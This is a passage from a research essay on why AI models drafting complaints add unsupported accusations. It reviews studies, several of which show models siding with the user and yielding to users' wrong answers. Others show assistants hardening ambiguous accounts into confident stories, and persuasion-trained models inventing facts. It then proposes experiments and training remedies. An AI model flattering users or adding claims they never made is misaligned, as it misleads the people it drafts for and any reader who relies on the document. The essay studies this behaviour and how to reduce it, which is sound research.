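On average, both models favoured a party more when that party was the user. Christian and Mazor measured each model's preference in logits, where each extra unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. GPT-4.1 shifted towards the user by an average of 9.34 logits, which multiplies the odds by about 11,000. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, shifted by an average of 16.10 logits and favoured the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them.

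Models often show extreme confidence when forced to answer in one word, so these figures exaggerate how much the label would matter in ordinary writing. But this study has the cleanest design of those on this question, because it changed only the user's identity and kept the facts, the wording of both stories and the request the same.

Telling the models to be fair did not work well. Qwen's shift stayed above 11 logits under every instruction the researchers tried. GPT-4.1 still showed a significant bias when told to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it favour the other party by 5.94 logits.

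Christian and Mazor reduced the bias with a method they call self-blinding. They replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side", so that a fresh copy of the model couldn't tell which party was the user, and then gave that copy's answer to the original model. GPT-4.1 adopted the blinded copy's answer in 79% of cases, and the bias was much smaller than under any of the instructions.

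The bias towards the user didn't disappear, because the models accepted the answer more often when it favoured the user. GPT-4.1 accepted it 83% of the time when it did and 76% when it didn't. Qwen's rates were 94% and 89%, although these can't describe the same set of cases as its reported overall rate of 85%, which is lower than both. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That is a strong reading of a seven-point gap, which could also arise if the label "my side" still influenced the models as it had before.

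A model drafting a complaint normally gets only one side of the story, so no rival account constrains the draft. A complaint is also meant to take a side, unlike a verdict on a dispute. Self-blinding would probably be easier to use for checking a draft than for writing one, because a model cannot write someone's complaint without being told which party they are.

### First person and third person

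A source account is nearly always in the first person, which alone may affect how the model handles it. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave three assistants 24 short descriptions of ambiguous social situations, such as a supervisor who had turned cold for no stated reason. Half were in the first person and half in the third. The assistants were GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash, accessed in March 2025.

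The assistants turned the narrator's tentative reading into a firmer story in 13 of 36 first-person cases and 7 of 36 third-person ones. They replaced it with a different but equally confident reading in 3 first-person cases and 6 third-person ones. One would expect this pattern if a model gave the person it was talking to the benefit of the doubt.

The numbers are small, though, and chance could easily explain the difference between 13 and 7 (a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.11). The difference also came entirely from the teacher–student and friendship situations, where the assistants extended the narrator's reading in 7 of 18 first-person cases and none of the 18 third-person ones. In the romantic and workplace situations combined, which include the closest match for an employment grievance, the counts were 6 and 7.

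The first-person and third-person prompts were comparable but not identical. In one of the paper's examples, an employee asks whether they are overthinking a supervisor's coldness, while the third-person version concerns a teacher and asks what might be going on. This difference in wording could lead a model to give a verdict in the first case and a list of possibilities in the second. One researcher did the coding, and the paper reports no formal measure of agreement.

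The assistants seldom left a situation open in either version, doing so in only 9 of the 72 responses. In all 18 workplace responses, the advice assumed an interpretation that the evidence didn't support. Of the 72 responses, 63 used words such as "maybe" or "it seems" but still steered towards one conclusion. A complaint could likewise include "it appears that my age was a factor", which sounds cautious but adds a cause that the declarant did not state.

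Yuan and colleagues argue that this is broader than sycophancy, since the assistants settled on a story even when they disagreed with the narrator. It is also broader than an inferred wish to win, because nobody in these prompts was preparing a case against anyone. If models tend to resolve ambiguity whenever they interpret people's behaviour, they could turn the remark about energy into an act of discrimination without inferring the user's goal. However, the system prompt included a request for help interpreting an ambiguous situation, whereas a user who requests a complaint isn't asking for an interpretation.

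In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues compared how language models respond to beliefs stated in the first and third person. They gave seven small models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects, preceded by a line endorsing a wrong answer, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose that answer 63.7% of the time on average, and every model chose it at least 46.6% of the time. The models agreed less often when the line said "They believe" instead of "I believe".

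Two further details suggest that this agreement involved little reasoning about the user. The researchers had some users claim to be beginners and others claim to be experts, such as a professor of computer science. The claimed expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points for any model, whereas a careful helper would presumably give more weight to the professor. At least two of the seven models, OPT and Pythia, are also base models, which were not trained to please anyone. They may have repeated the wrong letter simply because it had just appeared in the text.

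A language model processes text through a series of layers, and Wang and colleagues also estimated which answer a model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a preference for the correct answer normally formed in the middle to late layers. When the user had stated an opinion, that preference never became strong, and by around layer 19 the model favoured the user's answer. First-person opinions disturbed the later layers more than third-person ones.

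This suggests that a characterisation the user has already made will probably survive in the draft complaint, especially if it begins with "I". It is much weaker evidence about characterisations the user never made. The person in the Henderson account expressed no opinion about callousness, so the model had none to agree with.

These experiments all measured how far a model favours the user or the user's reading of events. None varied the user's goal while keeping the facts the same, so they are much stronger evidence of sycophancy than of the model inferring that the user wants to win.

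### Does characterisation help someone who wants to win?

Even if the model correctly infers that the user wants to win, characterising the facts only makes sense if it helps the complaint succeed. The evidence on outcomes is mixed, and it covers AI-assisted complaints in general, which differ from other complaints in many ways besides how much they characterise.

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers filed in US federal courts, in civil rights cases and a category called "other statutory". Nobody had recorded who used AI, so the study relied on three signs of it: sentences of similar length, words common in AI writing, and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT also scored high enough to be flagged, so the flagged group must include some that people wrote without AI.

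Among freely written complaints from after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones fared worse. The comparison covers only cases that had ended.

| Outcome or feature | Flagged as AI-assisted | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median, all cases) | 6.01 | 4.40 |

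The win rates are very weak evidence because they rest on 3 wins in 47 judgments against 28 in 333. The difference in dismissals is more solid, but it is still only an association. The flagged complaints came more often from people who had not appeared in the data before (79.4% against 70.2%), and inexperience could hurt a case regardless of how the complaint was written. AI might also encourage people with weaker claims to file. Many recent cases were still unfinished.

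Cohen-Sasson did not count settlements as dismissals, and the win rate covers only judgments. If a forceful complaint frightened a defendant into settling, as someone might hope it would, the study would record neither a dismissal nor a win.

Cohen-Sasson also points out that AI could help complainants as a group without improving anyone's odds of winning. The share of federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterwards. If their odds stayed the same, more of them would win in total, and some people value having their case heard even if they lose. Both points are reasons for an assistant to help with drafting, but not to add accusations.

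By contrast, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, the study of consumer finance complaints mentioned earlier, linked AI-assisted drafting to a higher chance of relief. The results probably differ because the two kinds of complaint have different readers. A federal judge has to disregard conclusory statements, while a bank's complaints department has no such rule and can refund a fee to close the matter. The department may also respond well to a complaint that is easier to follow, which would help the customer even without any characterisation.

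How much a plain draft helps someone who wants to win probably depends on who reads it. In a federal complaint, "callously" adds almost nothing and may distract from the facts that matter. In a first letter to a landlord or a bank, naming a legal wrong could get the letter to someone with the authority to act on it, although "I believe this was age discrimination" would presumably do that as well as "blatant discrimination".

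Experiments can separate wording from facts, which court records can't. Priest used the rewritten consumer complaints described earlier to test three automated systems, each of which had to choose between no action, a non-monetary remedy, and money. The systems were GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, and Jev, which gives a probability for each option.

When Priest compared two versions of the same complaint in different styles, the systems made different decisions about money in 2.6% to 6.3% of cases. These differences mostly cancelled out on average. Complaints written in the style of older, better-educated or higher-status people got slightly more generous results, but no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point in the main test.

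The facts in a complaint affected the three systems' decisions far more than its style did. The systems judged versions strengthened by adding a bank error and versions weakened by presenting the problem as the customer's own mistake or as something the customer had agreed to. The difference between the strengthened and weakened versions was 49 to 387 times as large as the biggest difference between styles, depending on the system. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate of monetary remedies differed by 91.5 percentage points between the strengthened and weakened versions.

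Priest did not design any of the styles to be accusatory, so the experiment doesn't show how a more accusatory version would do. Another part of the experiment comes a little closer to testing this. Before the decision, GPT-4o-mini rewrote complaints in a plain, neutral and polite style with the events in order, and the rewrites scored as less emotional than the originals. GPT-4o-mini then responded to changes in the facts 99% as strongly as before, and Jev 102% as strongly, so the less emotional wording did not weaken the effect of the facts.

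If human readers react similarly, a plain draft with the right facts may help someone who wants to win nearly as much as a forceful one, or more. The threshold in the expected-value model would then be close to 1 or impossible to reach, and a model that wrote "blatant discrimination" would have inferred the user's goal correctly but used the wrong means to achieve it.

A better grasp of what persuades readers would not necessarily solve the problem. Priest invented the added bank errors to test the systems, and they worked extremely well. A model that learned from their success might drop "callously" and invent a detail such as "she replaced me with someone younger", which would be much harder to spot. The prosecutors that Wei and colleagues trained to persuade jurors moved toward invention when nothing in the reward stopped them. A draft should therefore be judged by its success with the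 reader only if the declarant can also vouch for what it says.

The most useful additions for the person who wrote the Henderson account would be facts that only they can supply. They may know whether the manager gave another reason for the move, who else heard the remark, and whether the two younger colleagues had less experience of the account. If a model had correctly guessed that the person wanted to win, it would have good reason to ask about these facts before writing about a campaign.

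## What evidence would tell the explanations apart?

The three explanations predict different results when a researcher changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Collecting more letters like the Henderson draft won't show which one is right, because all three predict such letters.

| What changes | If the genre prior is the cause | If preference optimisation is the cause | If intent inference is the cause |
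|---|---|---|---|
| The document's name, from "complaint" to "incident log" | Much less characterisation, whatever the user wants | Little change, unless raters liked their logs plain | Less characterisation, but only if the user hasn't stated a goal |
| The user's stated goal, from winning to keeping an accurate record | Little change while the document is still a complaint | Little change | Much less characterisation, even in a complaint |
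| The user's side, from complainant to accused | Little change | Little change, unless raters rewarded taking the user's side | Less characterisation, because the accused wants the complaint to fail |
| The training stage | The base model already characterises about as much as people do | A clear rise at preference optimisation | The user's goal makes little difference to the base model and more to the later ones |
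| A reward model's scores for a plain and a characterised draft | No particular difference | Higher for the characterised draft, whatever the goal | Higher for the characterised draft only if the user wants to win |

Each column assumes a single cause, though real drafts may have several. Sycophancy would produce the same result as intent inference in the row about the user's side, but a stated goal wouldn't change its effect much. Nobody appears to have run the following four tests on complaints.

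### Changing the request

The cheapest test needs only access to an assistant. A researcher gives it the Henderson facts and asks for a document in the employee's name, using every combination of three factors:

- **Document:** a formal complaint or an incident log.
- **Stated aim:** to win, to have an accurate record, or no aim at all.
- **Person typing:** the employee, the accused manager, or a neutral clerk who writes up complaints.

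This makes 18 requests. All of them should give the account in the third person, with a separate line saying who is typing, because a switch from "I" to "she" could itself affect the draft. The clerk has nothing to win, so in the clerk's version the line reads "the employee wants to win".

The next table shows how many characterisations per 100 words the genre prior and intent inference each predict when the employee is typing. The rates are invented. They assume that, when the user states no aim, the model infers an 80% chance that the user wants to win if the document is a complaint and a 20% chance if it is a log.

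| Request | Genre prior alone | Intent inference alone |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, to win | 6 | 6 |
| Complaint, no aim | 6 | 5 |
| Complaint, for an accurate record | 6 | 1 |
| Log, to win | 1 | 6 |
| Log, no aim | 1 | 2 |
| Log, for an accurate record | 1 | 1 |

The two explanations make nearly the same predictions when the user states no aim, as in most requests. Their predictions differ completely for a complaint written for the record or a log written to win. Under intent inference, the document's name matters only as a clue to the user's aim, so its effect should disappear once the user states that aim. Whether it does is the most useful thing to test.

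The clerk's requests, like the union representative's in the earlier example, distinguish intent inference from sycophancy because only intent inference predicts a forceful complaint. The manager's requests are less useful because both explanations predict a milder draft.

An existing benchmark of social sycophancy contains 1,591 pairs of Reddit posts, each describing a dispute once from the original writer's perspective and once from the other party's. A model that clears both writers of blame is siding with whoever is speaking. But retelling the story also changes its wording and emphasis, so a cleaner design would keep the account fixed and change only a line saying which party the user is.

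The Henderson account covers only one dispute, so a real study would need perhaps 30 accounts and ten drafts for each request, or 5,400 drafts per model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design to study dialect. The researchers wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English with the same content, and scored only the parts of each reply that didn't repeat the request.

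This test provides little evidence about preference optimisation, because that training may raise the rate in all 18 cells without changing the pattern. To detect such an increase, a researcher needs to compare models from before and after the training.

### Following a model through training

The developers of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 have published checkpoints from each stage of training. A researcher can give the same accounts to the base, supervised, preference-tuned and final versions and compare their drafts with complaints that people wrote from those accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that people average 6 characterisations per 100 words and the checkpoints give this series:

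| Checkpoint | Rate per 100 words | Added at this stage | Share of the final rate | Rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 4 | 44% | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 2 | 22% | 1.5 |
| After preference optimisation | 9 | 3 | 33% | 1.5 |
| Final | 9 | 0 | 0% | 1 |

Preference optimisation added more to the rate of characterisation than supervised fine-tuning did, but both stages multiplied the rate by the same factor. The supervised model only reached the human rate, so all of the excess over human complaints came from preference optimisation. A study should report all three comparisons, because each measures something different.

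The base model is the hardest to measure because it may not write a complaint when asked for one. The usual solution is to show it a few example accounts, each followed by a finished complaint, and then the Henderson account. It will probably continue with a complaint, but it will also copy the style of the examples, so the result could look restrained or angry just because the examples were. A researcher should therefore try both restrained and angry examples, and give the later checkpoints the same ones.

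Qiu, Hu and colleagues faced this problem in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), when they compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 stage by stage. They gave the base models three examples, both with and without formatting, and used the results only as a reference point. Their main comparisons began with the supervised checkpoints, which could all answer the same plain prompt.

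Stage-by-stage studies of sycophancy show that results can depend heavily on the measure. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three benchmarks on every training stage of OLMo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. In all nine comparisons, the supervised checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-tuned model. Preference optimisation raised the score in only four comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. They concluded that preference optimisation is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

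That 92% is the supervised score as a share of the preference-tuned score, so it includes what the base model already had and understates the effect of preference optimisation. On the benchmark of agreement with users' opinions, Tülu 3 scored 72.1% as a base model, 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference optimisation. Preference optimisation therefore supplied 7.2 points of the 19.9-point rise, or 36%.

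Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They asked the model multiple-choice questions, challenged its correct answers with lines such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often it switched to a wrong one. The next table lists this measure below the three that Yang and colleagues used on the same model.

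| OLMo 3 7B | Base | Supervised | Preference-tuned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer after a series of rebuttals | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts their framing | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Abandons a right answer after a one-line challenge | Not reported | 12% | 32% | Little change |

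Depending on the measure, the largest increase comes from supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation or the final stage, which trains the model on tasks with checkable answers. Characterisation in complaints could follow any of these patterns or none. The third measure is probably the closest, since a model that validates the user might also write their complaint indignantly. Of its components, validation rose sharply at supervised fine-tuning, but the base models already tended to accept the user's framing.

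A researcher can also combine this test with the previous one by giving all 18 requests to every checkpoint. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions, using 81 versions of each question and 13 checkpoints from five model families. For complaints, the combined test would show when a model begins to respond to the user's goal and when its drafts become more heated.

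Kou and colleagues developed a way to measure what a training stage favours without asking the model to write anything. They took two replies with the same content, one in the user's dialect and one in standard English, and calculated how much each stage changed the probability of each reply. For complaints, the researcher would use a plain draft and a characterised one, and a request that states either goal:

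> goal bonus = [gain(characterised, win) − gain(plain, win)] − [gain(characterised, record) − gain(plain, record)]

Here "gain" is the average change in log probability per token from one checkpoint to the next. Suppose preference optimisation gives the characterised draft a gain of 0.05 and the plain draft 0.01, whichever goal the user states. The difference between the drafts is 0.04 for each goal, so the bonus is 0.04 − 0.04 = 0, and the training favoured forceful letters for everyone. Suppose instead that, for a user who wants a record, the characterised draft gains 0.00 and the plain draft 0.03. The bonus would then be 0.04 − (−0.03) = 0.07, and the training would have taught the model to fit the letter to the goal. Counting characterisations at each stage could easily fail to distinguish these two cases.

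The dialect results show how that can happen. Preference optimisation made models reply in standard English to nearly everyone, but it favoured matching a user's British or Australian spelling over matching African American English or Singlish. Kou and colleagues found this difference in all ten model families after adjusting for how probable each reply had been before optimisation. However, they devised that analysis after seeing some of the data, and their planned analysis gave a clear result in only two families, so their method is more useful here than their finding.

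### Scoring drafts that differ in one word

The third test gives reward models minimal pairs, two texts that are identical except for the feature under test. The easiest pair changes one word in the Henderson letter, so that "She said they needed someone with more energy" becomes "She admitted they needed someone with more energy". Both drafts have the same number of words, so a preference for length can't explain a higher score for the second.

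Adding "callously" makes one draft a word longer, so the plain draft needs a neutral extra word, such as "then", to match its length. The change might also make the letter read better or worse overall. To control for this, a separate judge can score both drafts for clarity, organisation and other qualities unrelated to characterisation, and the researcher can keep only the pairs with equal scores.

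Two further changes would make the result easier to interpret:

1. Add a line to the account that supports the characterisation, such as "When I told her I was upset, she laughed and said she didn't care." If the reward model prefers "callously" just as strongly without this line, it is rewarding the word regardless of the facts.
2. State the user's goal. If the preference for "callously" disappears when the user wants an accurate record, the reward model is rewarding letters that suit the goal.

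If a reward model scored the forceful draft higher in every version, that would be good evidence for the preference explanation, because a small gap in scores can greatly change how often a trained model writes such drafts. But the preference may not come from raters. Developers usually build a reward model from a base model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma had systematically different values. Such differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from different base models and controlled the source and amount of preference data. A reward model might therefore score "blatant discrimination" highly because the phrase was common in the complaints its base model was trained on. Training reward models on the same comparisons but from several base models would show how much of the preference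 comes from the base model and how much from the raters.

### Searching the training data

The fourth test is an audit of preference data. The researcher finds comparisons where the prompt asks for a complaint or similar letter, then counts the unsupported characterisations in the winning and losing answers. If winning answers contain more of them than losing answers of the same length, the comparisons rewarded characterisation. Such prompts may be rare, which would leave few pairs to count.

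Attribution traces phrases in the draft back to the training text. OLMo 3's training text is public, so a researcher can search it for "blatant discrimination" and "ongoing campaign" and sort the matches into categories such as grievances, templates and court opinions. This would be harder for Tülu 3, because it starts from Llama 3.1, whose training text is not public. A match shows only that the model could have learned the phrase from that document, since common phrases appear in thousands of places.

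Yang and colleagues used a more general method to study sycophancy. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to agreement with the user, as Fein and colleagues did for hedging. Adding this direction to the model's activity made it more sycophantic, though the effect was very small in OLMo 3. They then measured how strongly each set of training examples activated the direction. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning, where the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples as in preference optimisation. A similar direction for characterisation could help identify datasets that might cause the behaviour, but a high score wouldn't prove that a dataset caused it.

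An audit can also miss a real cause. Blank and colleagues found almost no sycophancy in OLMo 3's preference data. A model judged that 5.93% of the winning answers and 6.41% of the losing ones agreed with the user. When only one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer won 10.6% of the time. Yet training on this data made the model much more sycophantic, and removing the 60,000 most suspicious comparisons didn't reduce the effect. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) also found very little of the signal using a model judge and several measures of internal activity.

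The explanation seems to lie in which model wrote each answer. In about half of the comparisons, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the winning answer and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the losing answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to give in to a challenge. Training on these comparisons produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when Blank and colleagues swapped the winning and losing labels. The trained model had apparently learned the overall difference between the two models, although no single comparison showed it.

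A rise in characterisation at preference optimisation in OLMo 3 might not support the preference explanation for complaints, because it might occur only because larger models write more forceful letters than smaller ones, without any person or judge having preferred those letters. An audit of the preference pairs might find nothing, so the researcher would also need to measure how the models that wrote the answers draft complaints.

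Retraining gives the strongest evidence because the researcher controls the data. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026), adding 2,000 labelled examples to otherwise identical fine-tuning data made a model better at telling human from AI-written text in newspaper and textbook passages, but inverted its judgements of chat messages. A complaint study could add 2,000 plain complaints to one of two otherwise identical training runs, then test both models on letters to landlords and banks as well as workplace grievances.

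The amount of data matters too. Kou and colleagues added dialect pairs to a model's preference data and found no effect on unfamiliar dialect features with 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs, but they did find one with 60,000, a third of all the pairs. So if a small addition of plain complaints had no effect, that would not rule out preference optimisation.

### Three of the tests on another writing habit

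*Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) combined versions of the last three tests to study a different habit, the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). Its English counterpart, "it's not X, it's Y", is notorious as a sign of AI writing. The habit resembles unsupported characterisation because the writer often rejects a view that nobody has expressed.

Five commercial models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, answered 1,061 Chinese prompts. They used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as people did. The human writers were answering different prompts, and their rate is based on only 38 uses, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

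Peng and colleagues then asked whether each use was needed. If a user has said that upgrading the processor didn't help, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but the disk" addresses a possibility the user has raised. If nobody has mentioned the CPU, the first half is unnecessary. A model classified 307 uses by the commercial models and 33 by people, with a human check on the classifications for the commercial models.

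| Kind of use | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Correct but not needed | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| False or otherwise faulty | 1.3% | 3.0% |

Two linguistically trained annotators, working independently, agreed on 77 of 100 cases, so the boundary between needed and unneeded uses is blurry. But checking only for errors would have missed nearly all the unneeded uses, much as checking dates and names would find nothing wrong with the Henderson draft.

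To test whether reward models favoured the construction, the researchers compared each original sentence with two edited versions. One reversed the order to "Y, not X" and the other kept only Y. The next table covers pairs with equal scores for general quality and leaves out ties.

| Reward model | Preferred the original to "Y, not X" | Preferred the original to Y alone |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 78.3% | 68.4% |
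| Skywork | 73.2% | 69.2% |
| OffsetBias | 73.1% | 52.7% |
| ArmoRM | 54.5% | 69.1% |
| InternLM2 | 36.4% | 53.8% |

The first comparison is better controlled than the second, because deleting X also shortens the answer. Three of the five reward models clearly preferred the original order, and InternLM2 preferred the reverse. A complaint study should test several reward models, because any single one could be unrepresentative. Each figure is also based on fewer than 75 pairs.

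Two model judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol, also compared the versions, on a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original. When the original made a contrast that the context gave no reason to make and the alternative kept only Y, Claude's scores averaged 0.630 and GPT's averaged 0.519. Neither judge's preference depended noticeably on whether the contrast was needed. In one case, the answer denied that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was simply about his finally winning, which nobody had claimed. Claude called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it read "smoothly and passionately". If judges treat "callously" the same way, they will reward it whether or not the account supports it.

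The checkpoint results fit this pattern but are less certain. Across 12 checkpoints from five open model families, the construction became more common after supervised fine-tuning in all five families, and rose again after preference optimisation in the two that had a checkpoint from that stage. In Tülu 3, the rate rose by 0.019 uses per 10,000 characters at supervised fine-tuning and 0.154 at preference optimisation. In OLMo 2, the increases were 0.077 and 0.124. However, OLMo 2's increase at supervised fine-tuning becomes a decrease if the analysis leaves out answers cut off at the length limit.

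The audit of preference data is the weakest part. After adjustment for length and the proportion of Chinese text, neither Tülu 3's data nor OLMo 2's showed a clear difference in how often winning and losing answers contained the construction. Before adjustment, winning answers contained it 14.7% more often in Tülu 3's data and 26.5% more often in OLMo 2's. The construction was also very rare, appearing in 86 winning and 75 losing answers among Tülu 3's 271,958 pairs.

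The open checkpoints also rarely used the construction. Their highest rate was 1.41 times per 10,000 Chinese characters, and ten of the 12 stayed below 0.5, compared with 0.94 for people and 2.38 to 8.68 for the commercial models. The stage results therefore reflect small changes in models that mostly used the construction less than people do. Whatever made it so common in commercial models may be missing from the open ones. The same could be true of complaints, so a low rate of characterisation in OLMo 3 would be weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude.

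### How training reduces variety

A model might also write forceful complaints because training has taught it to write only one kind of letter. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers to each prompt from versions of OLMo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version learns to reason step by step from examples that two models wrote. The Instruct version starts from Think's supervised checkpoint and trains on a broader mix of examples. The RL-Zero version skips supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation.

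| Version of OLMo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7% | 93% |

The figures are percentages of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks. Think and Instruct ended up with similar diversity but lost it at different stages, which suggests that the data matter as well as the training method. Think had little variety left for preference optimisation to remove. Some of the loss was desirable, because on tasks with a right answer, some of the base model's variety was mistakes.

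The answers became more alike in meaning while their vocabulary stayed as varied or became more varied. Ten drafts of the Henderson complaint could therefore use "callously", "heartlessly" and "coldly" and still make the same accusation each time. A researcher who counted only repeated words might think the model was producing varied letters. The distribution also matters, because the average number of characterisations per letter could rise from 4 to 9 either because every letter became angrier or because the plain letters disappeared.

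Different models can also become more alike. Qiu and colleagues found that OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's answers grew closer in meaning during preference optimisation (the distance between them fell from 0.252 to 0.172), but their opening and closing phrases became more distinct. So if several assistants make the same accusation in different words, the accusations could still have a common cause.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

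The causes' effects multiply rather than add. Suppose a plain log contains 1 characterisation per 100 words, asking for a complaint triples the rate, and preference optimisation doubles it. The trained model's complaints then contain 6 per 100 words. Without the complaint genre, the rate would fall by 4, or 67%, and without preference optimisation it would fall by 3, or 50%. These shares add up to 117%, so it makes no sense to say what percentage of the problem each cause accounts for.

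When causes multiply the rate, they can also appear to interact when they don't. In the same example, asking for a complaint adds 2 characterisations before preference optimisation and 4 after it, but it triples the rate both times. Researchers should therefore compare ratios, or the logarithms of the rates, before concluding that one cause changes the effect of another.

Supervised fine-tuning is difficult to assign to any one explanation. A typical grievance letter would teach the model the genre, while a letter by a helpful writer making the user's strongest case would teach it what users want, but the two letters could be word for word the same. Yang and colleagues point out that other models wrote much of the supervised data for the open models they tested. Those other models had already had preference training, so rater preferences may influence the new model during supervised fine-tuning,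 before its own preference training begins.

To separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the order of training stages, researchers could apply preference optimisation both directly to a base model and after supervised fine-tuning, as *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) did. If characterisation rose in both cases, supervised fine-tuning would not be necessary for the effect. But the comparison would be difficult if the base model rarely wrote a usable letter.

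Stating a goal also changes the type of document the prompt implies. "I want to win" makes a demand letter more likely, and "for my own records" suggests a log, so a change in the draft could come from either the goal or the document type. A researcher can reduce this problem by giving the model a fixed heading and opening paragraph for the complaint and asking it to continue. This fixes the document type, though the goal could still affect what kind of complaint the model writes.

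Most people use closed commercial assistants, and only the developers can compare these models' checkpoints, score drafts with their reward models or search their training data. Outside researchers can still vary the request, so intent inference and sycophancy are the easiest explanations to test on these assistants. If the drafts change a lot when the stated goal changes, that would show that the model takes the goal into account, but not whether it learned to do so from example answers or from raters' choices.

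## Which remedy does each explanation imply?

If the genre prior causes the drift, the remedy is to ask for a different kind of document or to show the model plainer examples. If preference optimisation causes it, developers need to change what training rewards. If intent inference causes it, the model needs better information about what the user wants and what would help them get it. Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies by counting unsupported characterisations in complaints. The trials described below used police reports, witness statements, legal benchmarks and science summaries.

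A remedy can work even if it doesn't address the cause. Penalising unsupported claims during training would probably make them rarer, whether the model had learned to make them from demand letters or from raters' choices. A remedy's success is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation.

### Changing the document

If the genre explanation is right, the simplest remedy is to ask the model for a dated chronology first and then have it turn that into a complaint. The user can check a chronology quickly, and it stays in the conversation as an example of plain wording.

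Asking for a chronology first and then a complaint may help only a little, because the second request brings the complaint genre back. In the earlier invented example, the phrase "formal complaint" made the odds of a grievance letter 9 to 1, which gave an expected 5.5 characterisations per 100 words. Suppose that a chronology is four times as common in the plain genre as in grievance letters. Including one would cut the odds of a grievance letter to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%, and the expected rate to 0.69 × 6 + 0.31 × 1, or about 4.5. The user might do better to keep the chronology as the body of the complaint and ask the model only for an opening and a closing line.

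A chronology can also introduce errors. The Henderson account dates the move to 3 March but gives no date for the manager's remark. Since a chronology needs a date for each entry, a model may give the remark the same date. Telling the model to write "date not given" where the account has no date should make this less likely.

A form with separate fields for facts and claims leaves less for the model to rewrite. Under this remedy, the Henderson complaint could look like this:

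> **What happened:** On 3 March my manager moved me off the Henderson account. Two younger colleagues stayed on it.
>
> **What people said:** My manager said they needed someone with more energy. (Exact words and date not given.)
>
> **About you:** I am 58.
>
> **What you think the reason was:** [for you to complete]
>
> **What you want to happen:** [for you to complete]

The model has to leave the last two fields empty. If it filled them in, "because of my age" would only move from one box to another. A study of this remedy should therefore count additions in the whole form, not just in the fields for facts.

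An employer or advice charity could also put a few restrained complaints in the prompt as examples. Nieth and colleagues had only limited success with this in other kinds of writing. Each example should include the source account as well as the letter, so that the model can learn how closely the letter follows the account.

Developers could rebalance the training text by adding plain complaints or removing some demand-letter templates. That might make the wording milder, but the letters would still appear without the accounts they were based on. Pairing letters with those accounts would probably be more useful than adding more letters.

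To show that a genre remedy, such as a plainer format, works, a researcher would need to find that it reduces unsupported characterisations in the finished complaint when the user's stated goal stays the same. If it reduces them only when the user states no goal, the format is probably working as a hint about what the user wants.

### Changing what training rewards

A developer could help raters notice invented claims by showing each draft beside the source account, highlighting every claim that has no match in the account, and asking raters to judge those claims before choosing a draft.

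It would be better still to score fidelity separately, since a single choice between two letters mixes it up with tone and layout. The developer can then subtract a penalty from the reward:

> reward = quality − penalty × number of unsupported claims

In the earlier example, the reward gap is 0.5, β is 0.1 and 20% of drafts are forceful before training. Suppose each forceful draft contains seven unsupported claims and each measured draft contains none.

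| Penalty per claim | Reward gap in favour of the forceful draft | Forceful drafts after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 53% |
| 0.071 | About 0 | 20% |
| 0.1 | −0.2 | 3% |

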